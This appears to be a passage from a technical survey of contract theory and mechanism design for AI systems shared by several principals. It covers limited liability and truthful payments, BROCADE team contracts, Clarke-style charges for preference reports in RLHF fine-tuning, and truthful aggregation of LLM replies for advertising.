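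To prove individual rationality, note that an honest principal's utility is exactly her rebate:

$$\max_a W_a(b_{-i}, v_i) - \max_a W_a(b_{-i})$$

This difference cannot be negative, for the same reason as under Clarke's rule. The agent could still take a′, the action best for the others alone, and the model excludes negative values.

This reasoning also supports a stronger guarantee, that a principal's utility is at least her expected value from a′, which is what she would get by staying out and benefiting for free from what the others brought about. Legal gets 10 by taking part and would get 6 from quick work as a free rider. Support and sales each get 7 and would each get 3 as free riders. The guarantee matters for a shared assistant because a department might keep using it without paying. It assumes that the other principals would report the same values if that department stayed out.

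An honest principal also ends with the same utility in every outcome. In a good month, Legal gains 20 and pays 10, and in a bad month it receives only the rebate of 10, so it ends with 10 either way. The developer therefore bears all the risk, even though Alon and colleagues assume that principals can bear risk better than agents. In this example, the developer also loses 8 on average, because careful work costs it 16 and brings in 8. The contract ensures that the principals are willing to participate, but not that the agent is, and it breaks limited liability whenever it charges the agent.

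### What the rule-maker has to know

Dütting and colleagues note that a single principal's most profitable contract depends on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities, and that small errors can change it greatly. Under the auction-inspired contract, the agent's choice is less sensitive to such errors. The developer earns 40 more in a good month than in a bad one, so it makes the efficient choice even if the company has misjudged the developer's costs.

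But an error in the assumed probabilities can give the principals a reason to misreport, because the rebates depend on those probabilities. Suppose the company believes that careful work leads to a good month 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 80 per cent. For every extra dollar that legal reports, its rebate rises by 90 cents, while the rest of its payment rises by only 80 cents on average. Legal gains 10 by reporting 120 instead of 20, and it could gain more by exaggerating further. A department could notice this without private knowledge of the developer's methods, since a few years of monthly results would reveal the true rate.

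Estimates of this kind are unlikely to be exact for an AI system. Dütting and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a brand's marketing campaign. They suggest tying the price to profit or audience engagement, whereas providers usually charge by the amount of text or by subscription. If several brands shared the agent under an auction-inspired contract, the platform would have to estimate how each way of running the agent affected each brand's audience engagement. Every new version of the underlying model could make those estimates out of date.

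### Teams of agents

An AI service may also depend on several firms whose effort is hidden, such as a model developer and a company that supplies its data. In *BROCADE*, Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026) study a project that several agents can help succeed by working, each at a known cost. Each principal has one private number, her value for success, and the contract can exclude her from the benefits. The aim is to maximise the expected value to the included principals, without subtracting the agents' costs.

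When each principal reports only one number, a contract can be made truthful exactly when a higher bid never lowers a principal's chance of benefiting from success. That chance also determines her payment. In the example with one developer, legal's chance of a good month rises from 30 to 80 per cent when its bid reaches 12. For legal to bid honestly, it must be indifferent at that point, so it must pay 12 × 0.5 = 6 more on average for careful work, the same amount as before.

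In Shi and colleagues' model, principals pay only if the project succeeds. Legal would then pay 6/0.8 = 7.5 in a good month, and support and sales would pay 1.25 each. These payments total 10, but the developer needs a bonus of 32 to work carefully, so someone else would have to supply the other 22. A broker in the model collects from the principals and pays the agents, which makes any such gap easy to see.

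A truthful contract can guarantee a constant fraction of what the principals could achieve by spending their entire combined value on the agents, but only if the broker can cover any shortfall between what the principals pay and what the agents receive. Shi and colleagues also compare contracts with the best result achievable on a given budget. When that budget is at least the largest single value, no deterministic truthful contract can guarantee any fixed fraction of that result, even with two agents. Randomized contracts can do better, but the fraction they guarantee falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of agents.

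A smaller budget allows a better guarantee. Shi and colleagues set the budget at a quarter of the most that a single price could raise from at least two principals. The three departments could raise 30 at a price of 10 each, so the budget would be 7.5. The contract splits the principals into two groups at random and uses the bids of one group to set the amount the other must raise, so no principal can lower her own group's bill by underbidding. It falls short of the best result on that budget by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of principals and does not depend on the number of agents.

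## The clash between voluntary participation and never charging the agent

The auction-inspired contract makes the overseers willing to take part, but the developer can lose money under it. Suppose the legal, support and sales departments want every answer from their assistant checked before it goes out. Checking costs the developer $4,000 a month and always succeeds, while skipping the checks costs nothing and always fails. Each department values success at $1,500 a month and failure at $0. Checking is efficient because it is worth $4,500 a month in total and costs $4,000.

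Any two departments together value success at only 3, so without the third the developer would skip the checks. Each department therefore raises the highest possible welfare from 0 to 0.5 and receives that increase as a rebate. It pays 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on success and receives 0.5 on failure. The developer collects 3 if it checks and owes 1.5 if it doesn't, so it checks, even though it loses 1 after costs. The contract breaks limited liability because the developer would have to pay the departments after a failure.

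The departments gain 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Checking adds only 0.5 to welfare, and the other 1 comes from the developer, who loses that amount. Charging each department 1.33 would cover the cost, but a department's payment for a checked month can't depend on its own report. If legal valued success at 1.1 and the others still valued it at 1.5, checking would remain efficient, and legal would have to pay 1.33 for a success it values at 1.1.

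### A proof with one principal

Alon and colleagues prove that, in some settings, no contract can keep the principals truthful, always lead the agent to maximise welfare, and satisfy both individual rationality and limited liability. Their proof needs only one principal.

Suppose legal is the developer's only customer and could value success and failure at any non-negative amounts. The developer can skip the checks at no cost and succeed half the time, or check at a cost of 1 and always succeed. If legal values success at 3 and failure at 0, checking is efficient, with a welfare of 2 against 1.5. Checking raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so legal must pay at least 2 more for success than for failure to cover the developer's cost of 1. Under limited liability, the payment for failure can't be negative, so legal pays at least 2 for success.

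By the uniqueness theorem for truthful contracts, legal's average payment must equal a fixed amount plus the cost of the developer's action. Since checking costs 1 and legal pays at least 2, the fixed amount is at least 1. If legal instead valued both outcomes at 0, skipping the checks would be efficient, but legal would still owe the fixed amount. This violates individual rationality, which caps the fixed amount at 0 and therefore the payment for checking at 1.

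The gap between 2 and 1 is the developer's rent, the extra pay it can demand because its effort is hidden. If legal could see whether the developer had checked, it could pay exactly 1 for checking and nothing otherwise. In the example with three departments, hidden effort causes no difficulty, because a failure proves that the developer skipped the checks, yet the truthful payments don't even cover the cost.

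Both problems can occur together. In the earlier example of monthly updates, careful work cost the developer 16, and the departments paid a total of 8 on average. To make careful work worthwhile, they would have had to pay a bonus of 32 for a good month, or 25.6 on average. The shortfall of 17.6 consists of 8 in unpaid costs and 9.6 in rent.

The clash disappears if everyone knows the principals' values. Alon and colleagues point out that each principal could then pay her value for the outcome. In the checking example, each department would pay 1.5 on success and nothing on failure, leaving the developer with 0.5. The departments could also pay 1.33 each and keep the 0.5.

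Alon and colleagues compare their theorem with that of Myerson and Satterthwaite, under which efficient trade between a buyer and a seller can require an outside subsidy. If we regard the agent as the organiser of the trade, limited liability prevents it from supplying that subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result requires two traders with private information, but Alon and colleagues prove theirs with only one principal. Since there are then no other reports to average over, requiring honesty to be best on average is no weaker than requiring it to be always best.

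*Buying Opinions* (2022) finds a similar conflict when a principal pays an agent to gather information. If the agent is risk-neutral and has no limited liability, the principal can give it efficient incentives to gather any feasible information that never leaves the agent completely certain. If limited liability means the agent can't be charged whatever the outcome, this is sometimes impossible, because the payments have to punish the agent for being wrong.

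### The exact test

Some settings allow a contract with all the desired properties. Alon and colleagues identify them by comparing the least the agent must receive with the most the principals can be charged.

The least average payment that induces action a is

$$k_a = \min_{w \geq 0} \mathbb{E}[w(o) \mid a]$$

where w(o) is the total payment for outcome o and the minimum covers only payments that make a the agent's best choice. For checking, k is 4, which the departments could pay as 4 on success and nothing on failure.

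The most that individual rationality allows principal i to pay on average is

$$m_i(b) = \min_{v'_i} \max_a W_a(b_{-i}, v'_i) - W_{a^*(b)}(b_{-i})$$

where W is declared welfare, a*(b) is the action that maximises it and v′ᵢ ranges over every valuation the principal might have. The minimum appears because the fixed part of her payment can't depend on her own report. It has to be low enough for the version of her that gains least from taking part.

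A contract with all the desired properties exists exactly when

$$k_{a^*(b)} \leq \sum_i m_i(b)$$

for every possible set of reports b. If a department might value success at nothing, its limit is its Clarke payment. In the checking example, each limit is 0 − (3 − 4) = 1, so the limits add up to 3, which is less than 4, and no such contract exists.

Higher values increase the shortfall. The table assumes that all three departments value success equally and that any non-negative value was possible.

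| Value to each department | Welfare from checking | Most each can be charged | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At a value of 2, any two departments would justify the checks without the third, so no department's report changes the decision and none can be charged. Alon and colleagues use a case like this to show how the auction-inspired contract fails. If the payments all average zero and none can be negative, the agent never receives anything and won't take a costly action.

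*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies common agency under a weaker form of limited liability, in which only the total payment to the agent must be non-negative, so the agent may pay one principal out of what it receives from another. For truthful contracts, this doesn't change whether a solution exists, because Alon and colleagues derive the lower limit k from the total payment alone, and whenever the test is passed, they can construct a contract in which no individual payment is negative.

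### When the possible values are limited

Now suppose everyone knows that each department values success at between 1.4 and 2. Legal gains least when it values success at 1.4. If the other two departments value it at 1.5, welfare is 4.4 − 4 = 0.4, so legal can pay at most 0.4 − (−1) = 1.4. The same limit applies to each department, whatever the others report. The three limits total 4.2, which is more than 4, so a contract exists.

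Alon and colleagues start with the cheapest schedule that induces the action, here 4 on success and nothing on failure. They divide it among the principals so that no principal's average share exceeds her limit. An equal split gives each department a share of 1.33 on success. Each department also pays the difference between its limit and its average share, about 0.067, whatever the outcome, so it pays 1.4 on success and about 0.067 on failure. A department with a value of 1.5 keeps 0.1.

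The developer collects 4.2 on success and 0.2 on failure. After its costs, it ends with 0.2 whether it checks or not. The contract therefore works only because the developer is assumed to take the efficient action when indifferent. In this example, the departments can break the tie by each paying 1.4 on success and nothing on failure. The developer then earns 0.2 by checking and nothing by skipping. If the lowest possible value were exactly 1.33, there would be no money left over to break the tie.

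But this success depends on the reports never affecting the decision. If every department values success at 1.4 or more, the total is at least 4.2, so checking is always efficient and the contract amounts to a posted price of 1.4. If the common range instead included values on both sides of 1.33, the reports would matter and the test would fail. For example, if all three values were just above 1.33, checking would be efficient, but each department's limit would be just below 1.33.

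A known minimum value for every outcome is more useful. Suppose each department values the assistant at no less than 1.4 even when nobody checks its answers, and may place any additional value on successful checks. Each limit rises by 1.4, so the total is always enough to pay for the checks. If the additional value is 1.5 for each department, the limit is 2.4, which consists of a 1.4 charge for access and a Clarke payment of 1. The reports now determine whether the developer checks. This solution works only if a department that refuses to pay loses the assistant, which is easier to arrange for a subscription than for a tool the whole company shares.

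Alon and colleagues also apply the test to their two examples of inefficient first-price contracts, and both pass. In the example with ten principals, each costly action benefits only one principal, who can be charged its full cost. In the example with an idle agent, the principal values every outcome at 2 or more, which leaves enough to pay the agent's rent.

### Two algorithms

Alon and colleagues prove that a computer can run the test and calculate the payments in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the numbers of principals, actions and outcomes. Both algorithms solve linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved with known fast methods.

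The payment algorithm takes the reports and the outcome. It solves one linear program for each principal to find her limit, and another to find the cheapest schedule for the efficient action. If the limits add up to less than the cost of the schedule, it returns "Impossible". Otherwise, it solves a last program to divide the schedule among the principals, then calculates each payment.

The test must cover infinitely many possible reports, but it needs only one linear program per action. For each action, the second algorithm finds the reports with the lowest total limit among those that make the action efficient. If the agent can be paid in that worst case, it can be paid whenever that action is efficient. In the checking example, skipping always passes because it requires no payment, so only checking needs testing.

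The program that finds the cheapest payment schedule is a standard tool of contract theory. Dütting and colleagues, who trace it to work by Grossman and Hart in 1983, warn that payments from such programs can lack any clear interpretation and may even reward the agent less for a better outcome. An overseer who sees only their own bill would have trouble checking that the algorithm treated them correctly.

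The algorithms also need the right range of possible values. If the legal department valued success at 1.2 but the published range began at 1.4, it would pay 1.4 and lose 0.2. The range should come from evidence that the departments can't influence, such as the cost of past errors, because departments that supplied it themselves could understate it to lower their payments.

### Estimating one principal's value from the others

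Weighted contracts always satisfy limited liability, but individual rationality only in some settings. In these contracts, Alon and colleagues replace each principal's report with an estimate based on the other principals' reports. They represent the similarities between principals as a graph whose links have weights between 0 and 1. No principal has a link to herself, and the weights on her report in the others' estimates add up to 1.

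Each report is first reduced by its lowest value, so that the worst outcome counts as 0. If b̂ᵢ is the estimate for principal i, the payment is

$$t_i(b,o) = \max_a W_a(b_{-i}, \hat b_i) - W_{a^*(b)}(b_{-i}, \hat b_i) + \hat b_i(o)$$

The second term can't exceed the first, and the estimate is never negative, so no payment is negative. The estimates add up to the sum of the reduced reports, so the agent has the same incentive as if it received everyone's reported value, and it chooses the efficient action. A principal can't change her own estimate, so honesty remains a dominant strategy.

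If the weights are equal and all three departments have a value of 1.5, each department's estimate is also 1.5. Each department pays 1.5 on success and nothing on failure, and the developer keeps 0.5. But if legal's value is 1 and the other two values are 1.75, legal pays 1.75 and loses 0.75. Individual rationality holds exactly when replacing a principal's valuation with its estimate never raises the maximum welfare, whatever the valuations are.

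This condition requires more than that principals usually agree. If values range from 1.4 to 2, legal might have a value of 1.4 while the other departments have 2, and no choice of weights can protect every department from this kind of overestimate. A weighted contract fails in that setting, although the algorithm's contract works.

Alon and colleagues prove that weighted contracts are individually rational when all principals' values for all outcomes fall within the same range and the top of that range is at most twice the bottom. In their example, three principals value each of two outcomes at between 10 and 15. The first principal values them at 11 and 13, but her estimates are 0 and 2.1, so she pays those amounts. Subtracting each report's lowest value from it keeps her estimates far below her actual values. The guarantee again comes from a known minimum, and would hold even if the principals'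 values were unrelated.

### A broker that can exclude principals

Alon and colleagues leave open whether a contract could always satisfy individual rationality and limited liability while coming close to the highest welfare. In the checking example, a simple price works in some cases. The developer offers to do the checking provided that all three departments agree to pay 1.33 each. If each department values success at 1.5, they all accept, nobody loses, and the developer recovers its cost. But if legal values success at 1 and the others value it at 2.5 each, legal refuses and the company loses an efficient project.

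If the developer can withhold the checked answers from legal, it can offer them to the other two departments for 2 each. Exclusion makes it harder for a department to rely on another's payment, but legal then loses answers that would have cost nothing extra to provide. Shi and colleagues give the broker in BROCADE this power to exclude.

The broker must promise each selected agent a payment on success equal to the agent's cost divided by the amount its work adds to the probability of success. For example, if an agent's work costs 2 and raises that probability from 50 to 75 per cent, the payment must be 2/0.25 = 8. An agent whose work makes little difference needs a large payment, because it can otherwise rely on the rest of the team. To choose the team, Shi and colleagues adapt an algorithm from *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), which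 studies teams that work for one principal.

The BROCADE contract that guarantees a constant fraction excludes nobody, but it can leave the broker with a deficit. In the checking example, it charges each department 1, so the broker must supply the remaining 1. In an example by Shi and colleagues, two principals each value success at 1 and the only agent needs a payment of 1. Either principal's value alone would justify the work, so neither pays and the broker supplies the full payment.

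The proof also guarantees less than 1/6,000 of the benchmark when there are too many possible teams to search, because its constants multiply to more than 6,000. With only a few agents, a broker could compare every team and choose the best, which would remove this loss but not the possible deficit.

Requiring a balanced budget creates a different difficulty, which Shi and colleagues demonstrate with two agents and one principal who has a positive value. Suppose the first agent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success and needs a payment of 10, and the second adds 90 points and needs 100. A principal who values success at 100 must pay that full amount to get the second agent, which leaves her with nothing. If she reports a value of 10 instead, she gets the first agent for 10 and gains 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 9 on average. Preventing this misreport requires a contract that leaves one of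 the agents unhired in a case where she could afford to hire that agent. With more extreme numbers, the resulting loss can approach everything the principal could have gained.

The 1/n limit on randomized contracts has the same cause. With n agents at steeply rising prices, each contract that might be drawn can serve the principal in only one of n such cases.

Shi and colleagues' balanced contract relies on exclusion. It randomly splits the principals into two groups. The group that could raise more at a single price provides the budget for the agents, which equals the amount the other group could have raised. The members of the paying group split this amount equally, and the broker excludes any who won't pay their share, along with the entire other group.

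With three departments, the smaller group has at most one member. If each department values success at 1.5, the budget is at most 1.5, so the developer never checks. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the benchmark budget is only a quarter of the departments' total value of 4.5, or 1.125, which wouldn't pay for the checks either.

With six such departments, the budget is enough only if the coin tosses split them into two groups of three, which happens 31 per cent of the time. One group then pays 1.5 per department and the other gets nothing. On average, the departments receive a value of 1.4 out of a possible 9. With twenty departments, the developer almost always checks, but the method excludes about half of the departments. It therefore suits a platform with many customers much better than a company with three departments.

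### Whether limited liability matters for an AI agent

Alon and colleagues justify limited liability by noting that a manager doesn't repay shareholders for a bad investment and a freelancer doesn't buy projects from clients. Their theorem doesn't establish whether an AI system needs the same protection, so the following answer is a deduction from their payment formula and from how developers train models.

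If the payment is a training score, limited liability is easy to satisfy. Only the part of the payment that varies with the outcome affects the agent's choice, so the developer can add the same constant to every score. In the checking example, the total scores are 3 for success and −1.5 for failure. Adding 1.5 makes them 4.5 and 0 without changing which action is better. If the developer also subtracts 4 from the score for checking, success scores 0.5 more than failure with or without the constant. Under the RLHF formula, with λ set to 1 and an initial model that checks half the time, the trained model checks 62 per cent of the time in both cases.

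The constant has to be the same for every available choice. If a model receives it at every step of a task, the model can earn more by taking longer. If refusing a task always scores 0, adding the constant only to completed tasks can change whether refusing is better.

Ties cause more trouble in training than negative scores do. The algorithm's payments of 1.4 and 0.067 leave the agent indifferent after its cost, so a model trained on them would still check half the time. The departments couldn't rely on the behaviour used to calculate their payments. But increasing scores is free, so the developer could multiply the lead of 0.5 by ten, and the model would then check more than 99 per cent of the time.

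An AI system that receives money or computing time is more like a human agent, since it can't pay back resources it doesn't have. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* imposes both limited liability and individual rationality for the agent, but assumes that the agent always takes part. A firm that runs an AI system can refuse to take part, and it usually has reserves to pay a penalty. Giving up limited liability wouldn't solve the firm's problem in the checking example, because the firm loses 1 even when it does everything right.

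A training score can make the model check, but the developer must still pay 4 for the computing time that the checks use, and truthful departments contribute only 3. If the cost were only a mathematical penalty for changing the model, nobody would have to pay it and there would be no shortfall. Reliable records of computing use could show whether the developer did the work, which would remove the rent from hidden effort. In the example of monthly updates, this would reduce the necessary payment from 25.6 to 16, but the departments would still pay only 8.

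A third party, such as the company's head office, could cover the shortfall. Each department would pay 1 on success and nothing on failure, and head office would add 1 on success. The developer would recover its cost of 4, all the overseers would remain truthful and willing to take part, and nobody would charge the developer after a failure. The developer would be indifferent between checking and skipping, so head office would have to add slightly more than 1 to give it a reason to check. This case differs from the subsidised projects that Aharoni and colleagues describe, in which the budget exceeds the project's value, because the checks here are worth more than they cost. The subsidy is needed because truthful payments don't raise enough money.

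Head office can't recover the subsidy from the departments afterwards without giving them a reason to underreport. If it divided the shortfall of 1 equally, each department would pay 1.33 in total. If Legal then reported 1.1 instead of 1.5, the checks would still go ahead, but the other two departments would pay 1.4 each before sharing the shortfall. Only 0.2 would remain to be shared, so Legal's total would fall to about 1.07. A subsidy also gives the departments a reason to collude. If each reported a value of 4, none would pay anything and head office would cover the whole cost, even if the checks were worth only 0.5 to each department.

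## From 2024: charging groups for influence on a fine-tuned model

If the overseers trust a provider to carry out the training it announced, hidden effort is not a concern, and the remaining problem is getting the overseers to report their preferences honestly. Sun and colleagues address this with an extension of the Clarke payment.

### The reports and the objective

Group i reports a size wᵢ, which is a whole number, and a reward model rᵢ, which gives every possible response a score. Scores can't be negative, and each group gives its favourite response a score of 1. In a second version of the model, each group's scores add up to 1 instead. A member's value for a trained model θ, written vᵢ(θ), is the average score of the responses that θ generates. Every member uses the finished model, so the group as a whole values it at wᵢvᵢ(θ). The provider chooses the model that maximises

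$$S(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\theta) - D(\theta)$$

where D is the penalty for drift from the initial model. D is usually the KL divergence times λ, but many of the results also hold for other measures of drift.

Suppose the legal and sales departments share an assistant that can give either a hedged or a blunt response. The initial model gives each response half the time, λ is 1, and each department counts as one member. Legal's true scores are 1 for the hedged response and 0.4 for the blunt one, while sales scores the hedged response 0.4 and the blunt one 1. If both report honestly, each response scores 1.4 in total, so training leaves the model unchanged. Each department then values the model at 0.70.

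If legal reports a score of 0 for the blunt response, the totals become 1.4 and 1, and the trained model hedges 60 per cent of the time. Legal's value rises to 0.76, and sales' value falls to 0.64.

### Why honesty fails without a charge

Legal's misreport is an instance of a general result. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can always gain by understating its score for its least favoured response, whatever the other groups report, as long as that score is above zero and the group doesn't score all responses equally. Understating the score makes training move probability away from that response. Only a group that scores every response equally never has a reason to misreport, because it doesn't care which model it gets.

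If sales also reports 0 for its less favoured response, the exaggerations cancel out and the model returns to hedging 50 per cent of the time. But the reports no longer show how much each department cares. Suppose legal's true score for the blunt response is 0.9, so it hardly minds which response users get. The model would hedge 38 per cent of the time if both departments reported honestly, but 50 per cent of the time if both exaggerated as far as they could, as if legal cared as much as sales.

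A group that already gives its least favoured response a score of 0 can still misreport the scores in between. Sun and colleagues derive a function that shows whether it gains by raising or lowering its score for a response x. With the KL penalty, this function simplifies to

$$\frac{r_i(x) - v_i(\theta)}{\lambda}$$

The group therefore gains by slightly overstating its score for any response it likes better than the trained model's average response, and by understating its score for any it likes less. For example, a department's true scores for three responses might be 1, 0.6 and 0. It gains by raising the 0.6 a little if it expects the model's average to be 0.5, or by lowering it if it expects 0.7. To misreport this way, a group needs some knowledge of what the other groups will report, but it can understate its least favoured response without that knowledge.

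A group can also overstate its size, which needs no knowledge of the other groups either.

### The extended charge

The usual Clarke payment covers only the participants' values, but the provider also cares about drift. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the penalty as part of the other groups' welfare. Let S₋ᵢ(θ) be the objective without group i's value but with the full penalty, let θ* be the model trained on all the reports, and let θ₋ᵢ be the model the provider would have trained without group i. Group i pays

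$$p_i = S_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - S_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

This charge is never negative, because θ₋ᵢ is by definition the best model for S₋ᵢ. As under the Groves payments, honesty about both scores and size is a dominant strategy because a group's utility is S(θ*), calculated with its own true values, minus a term it can't influence.

In the example, the model trained for sales alone would hedge 35 per cent of the time, and S₋ᵢ would be 0.744. The table shows the results for legal if sales reports honestly.

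| Legal's report (hedged, blunt) | Size reported | Hedged responses | Value to legal | Charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.4 (honest) | 1 | 50% | 0.700 | 0.044 | 0.656 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 60% | 0.759 | 0.123 | 0.636 |
| 1, 0.8 | 1 | 40% | 0.641 | 0.005 | 0.636 |
| 1, 0.4 | 2 | 65% | 0.787 | 0.175 | 0.613 |

Exaggerating raises the legal department's value by 0.059 but its charge by 0.079. The difference, 0.020, is how much the misreport lowers the provider's objective. The two departments' values always add up to 1.4 in this example, so the whole loss comes from needless drift.

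Departments can be charged even when they agree. Suppose sales had the same scores as legal. Either alone would move the model to 65 per cent hedged responses, and together they would move it to 77 per cent. Each department's presence raises the other's value by 0.074 but raises the drift penalty by 0.109, so each pays 0.035 for a change that both want. The provider collects this money even though the penalty is a term in a formula, not an expense it incurs. The total isn't tied to the cost of computing either, so it could be more than the provider spends on training, or much less.

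### Why other truthful charges differ only by a constant

If everyone knows the group sizes, any two truthful charges for the same training rule can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. This follows from a standard uniqueness theorem, which applies because the possible reward models form a connected set.

Group sizes are whole numbers, so when they are private there are gaps between the possible reports, and these gaps can destroy uniqueness. Sun and colleagues connect reports across the gaps using a reward model that scores every response equally, because a group that reports it has no effect on training, whatever its size. To get from a report of size 3 with one set of scores to a report of size 7 with another, we can gradually make the first scores equal, change the size from 3 to 7 without changing the model, then gradually introduce the second set of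 scores. The proof requires that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, which they show for the KL penalty and for a related measure, the χ² divergence.

A provider that wants to maximise the objective, keep the groups honest and never pay a group has to charge at least the extended Clarke payment in every case. If it also wants every group's utility to be non-negative, it can't add a fixed fee that applies in all cases. Suppose a group values only one response, the initial model gives that response 1 per cent of the time, and everyone else opposes it. The group gets at most 0.01 from the trained model, so an additional fee of 0.02 would make its utility negative.

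### Errors in the reward models

The proof of honesty assumes that the provider uses the exact scores the groups report, but in practice the provider may use estimates. Sun and colleagues show that if every score the provider uses is within ε of the reported one, group i can gain at most 2wᵢε on average by misreporting its reward model. The errors also lower the provider's objective by at most 2ε times the groups' total size.

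For a group of seven, an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.7, a tenth of the most the group could value any model. In the legal and sales example, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02, about as much as legal loses by exaggerating. Sun and colleagues argue that groups will tend to be honest when the effort of finding and making the best misreport outweighs the gain the bound allows. This argument is weakest for large groups, because the bound grows with the group's size while the effort of working out a misreport doesn't have to.

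The theorem also assumes that the provider finds the best model for the scores it has. If training stops short of that model, the bound no longer applies. The analysis doesn't cover groups that submit only comparisons between pairs of answers, as most human raters do. Sun and colleagues list that case as future work.

### One more training run for each group

To calculate the charges, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without each group. This takes one extra training run per group, so a provider with ten groups would train eleven models and deploy one. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

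Developers usually save intermediate versions of a model during training. The provider can search these for the version best for the other groups and use it in place of θ₋ᵢ. This needs no further training, and the charge stays non-negative if the search includes the final model. But a group's report affects which versions exist, so a group could in principle lower its charge by steering the training run. Honest reporting is therefore no longer guaranteed, although a group would find it hard to predict how its report would affect its charge.

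Alternatively, the provider can start a training run without group i and stop it early. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, because group i's report has no effect on this run. The charge cannot rise, so participation remains at least as attractive as before. However, the provider gives up revenue, and may even have to pay a group if the final model suits the others better than the unfinished one.

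In the example, the provider could stop the extra run before the first step and use the initial model. Legal would then pay nothing if it reported honestly and 0.079 if it reported a score of 0 for the blunt response. It would still lose 0.02 by exaggerating.

The uniqueness result implies that any shortcut that is truthful, never pays a group and never leaves one with negative utility must come arbitrarily close to the full charge for some reports. Sun and colleagues leave open how much an approximation that takes less computation must lose.

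### A test with Llama-2 7B

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In one task, the model acted as a general assistant, and one group wanted harmless answers while the other wanted humorous ones. In the other, it summarised Reddit posts, and one group wanted high-quality summaries while the other wanted faithful ones. An existing reward model represented each group's preferences. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

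Fully training a model for every combination of reports would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers trained one model for each reward model. They then merged these models in different proportions to get a finite list of candidates, and the provider chose the best one.

The experiments tested two kinds of misreport. A group could multiply its size by a factor α, or it could report β times its own reward model plus 1 − β times the other group's. When β is above 1, the group gives lower scores to whatever the other group likes, so it has to know the other group's preferences. In both tasks, the misreporting group's value and charge both rose with α and β. Its utility was highest when it reported honestly, with both factors equal to 1.

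The gains from misreporting are the more informative result, since they show that simple exaggeration can steer a real model. The success of the charge is less surprising, because the theorem guarantees that honesty is best if the groups' reports don't affect the list of candidates and the provider always finds the best one on it. The test doesn't show whether honesty is still best when each report leads to a new, imperfect training run. It also involved only two groups, and a program made their reports, so it provides no evidence of how people would respond to the charge.

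### What a group could do instead

The proof by Sun and colleagues establishes more than a utility of at least zero. An honest group's utility is

$$u_i = S(\theta^*) - S_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) \;\geq\; S(\theta_{-i}) - S_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) = w_i\, v_i(\theta_{-i})$$

The inequality holds because θ* maximises S. The right-hand side is the group's value for the model trained only on the other groups' reports. As under the auction-inspired contract, a group therefore does at least as well by taking part as by using that model for free.

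But a group may have better alternatives. The table compares them for legal, with sales reporting honestly.

| Legal's choice | Value to legal, after any charge |
|---|---|
| Have no assistant | 0 |
| Use the model trained for sales alone | 0.613 |
| Take part and report honestly | 0.656 |
| Use the initial model | 0.700 |
| Train a model for itself | 0.787 minus the cost of training |

The honest reports cancel out, so both departments pay 0.044 for a model identical to the one they started with. Legal would be better off without the fine-tuning. It should decline the service if it can keep using the initial model or train its own for less than 0.131.

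In general, an honest group can end up worse off than it would be with the initial model, but by no more than the other groups could gain from training without it. The risk is therefore greatest when the other groups have a lot to gain and want something different. Hospitals with similar needs face less risk than departments with opposing aims.

The provider can remove the risk by using the initial model as the benchmark for the charge, as in the example where it stopped the extra run before the first step. Each group then ends with at least its value for the initial model, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. But the provider may lose money. It would have to pay legal and sales 0.009 each if both preferred the hedged response.

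This conflict is unavoidable. In the original example, any truthful rule that always maximises the objective and never pays a group must charge legal at least 0.044. Legal's utility is then at most 0.656, less than the 0.700 it would get from the initial model.

### Charging for opinions, replies or words

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, charge people earlier, when they give their feedback. Each labeller assigns probabilities to all the candidate answers, rather than choosing one, to show how much she likes each. The platform combines these opinions into one. A labeller loses utility as the combined opinion moves away from her own, and she also faces a charge that depends on the reports. Park and colleagues design this charge so that each labeller does best by reporting honestly, and their rule for combining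 opinions maximises welfare. Without the charge, labellers could have the same reason to exaggerate as departments whose reports a developer averages.

The report is much simpler than a full reward model, and the method doesn't need a theory of how scores lead to choices. But the method assumes that labellers care about the combined opinion. A hired labeller who will never use the model has no such interest, and the platform would have to deduct the cost from her wages, so she might prefer other work.

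*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to charge for influence on a single reply without training the model. In its main example, a user asks how to bake cookies, and a seller of ingredients and a seller of kitchen equipment both want the reply to mention them. The platform generates several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports its value for every candidate. The platform then draws one reply at random, giving higher probabilities to replies that the advertisers value and that a reference model, chosen for its usefulness to users, would be likely to give.

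The reference model would rarely mention a brand, so the platform generates the candidates with a second model that has read short descriptions of the advertisers. It then corrects for the difference between the two models. Candidate y receives a weight of

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{con}}(y)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\right)$$

where π_ref and π_con are the probabilities that the reference model and the second model give to y, and τ controls how closely the platform follows the reference model. Suppose the second model is equally likely to generate a plain recipe and one that names a brand, but the reference model is ten times as likely to give the plain one. Without the advertisers' reports, the branded recipe has a 9 per cent chance. If τ is 1 and the advertisers value the branded recipe at 2 in total and the plain one at 0, its chance rises to 42 per cent.

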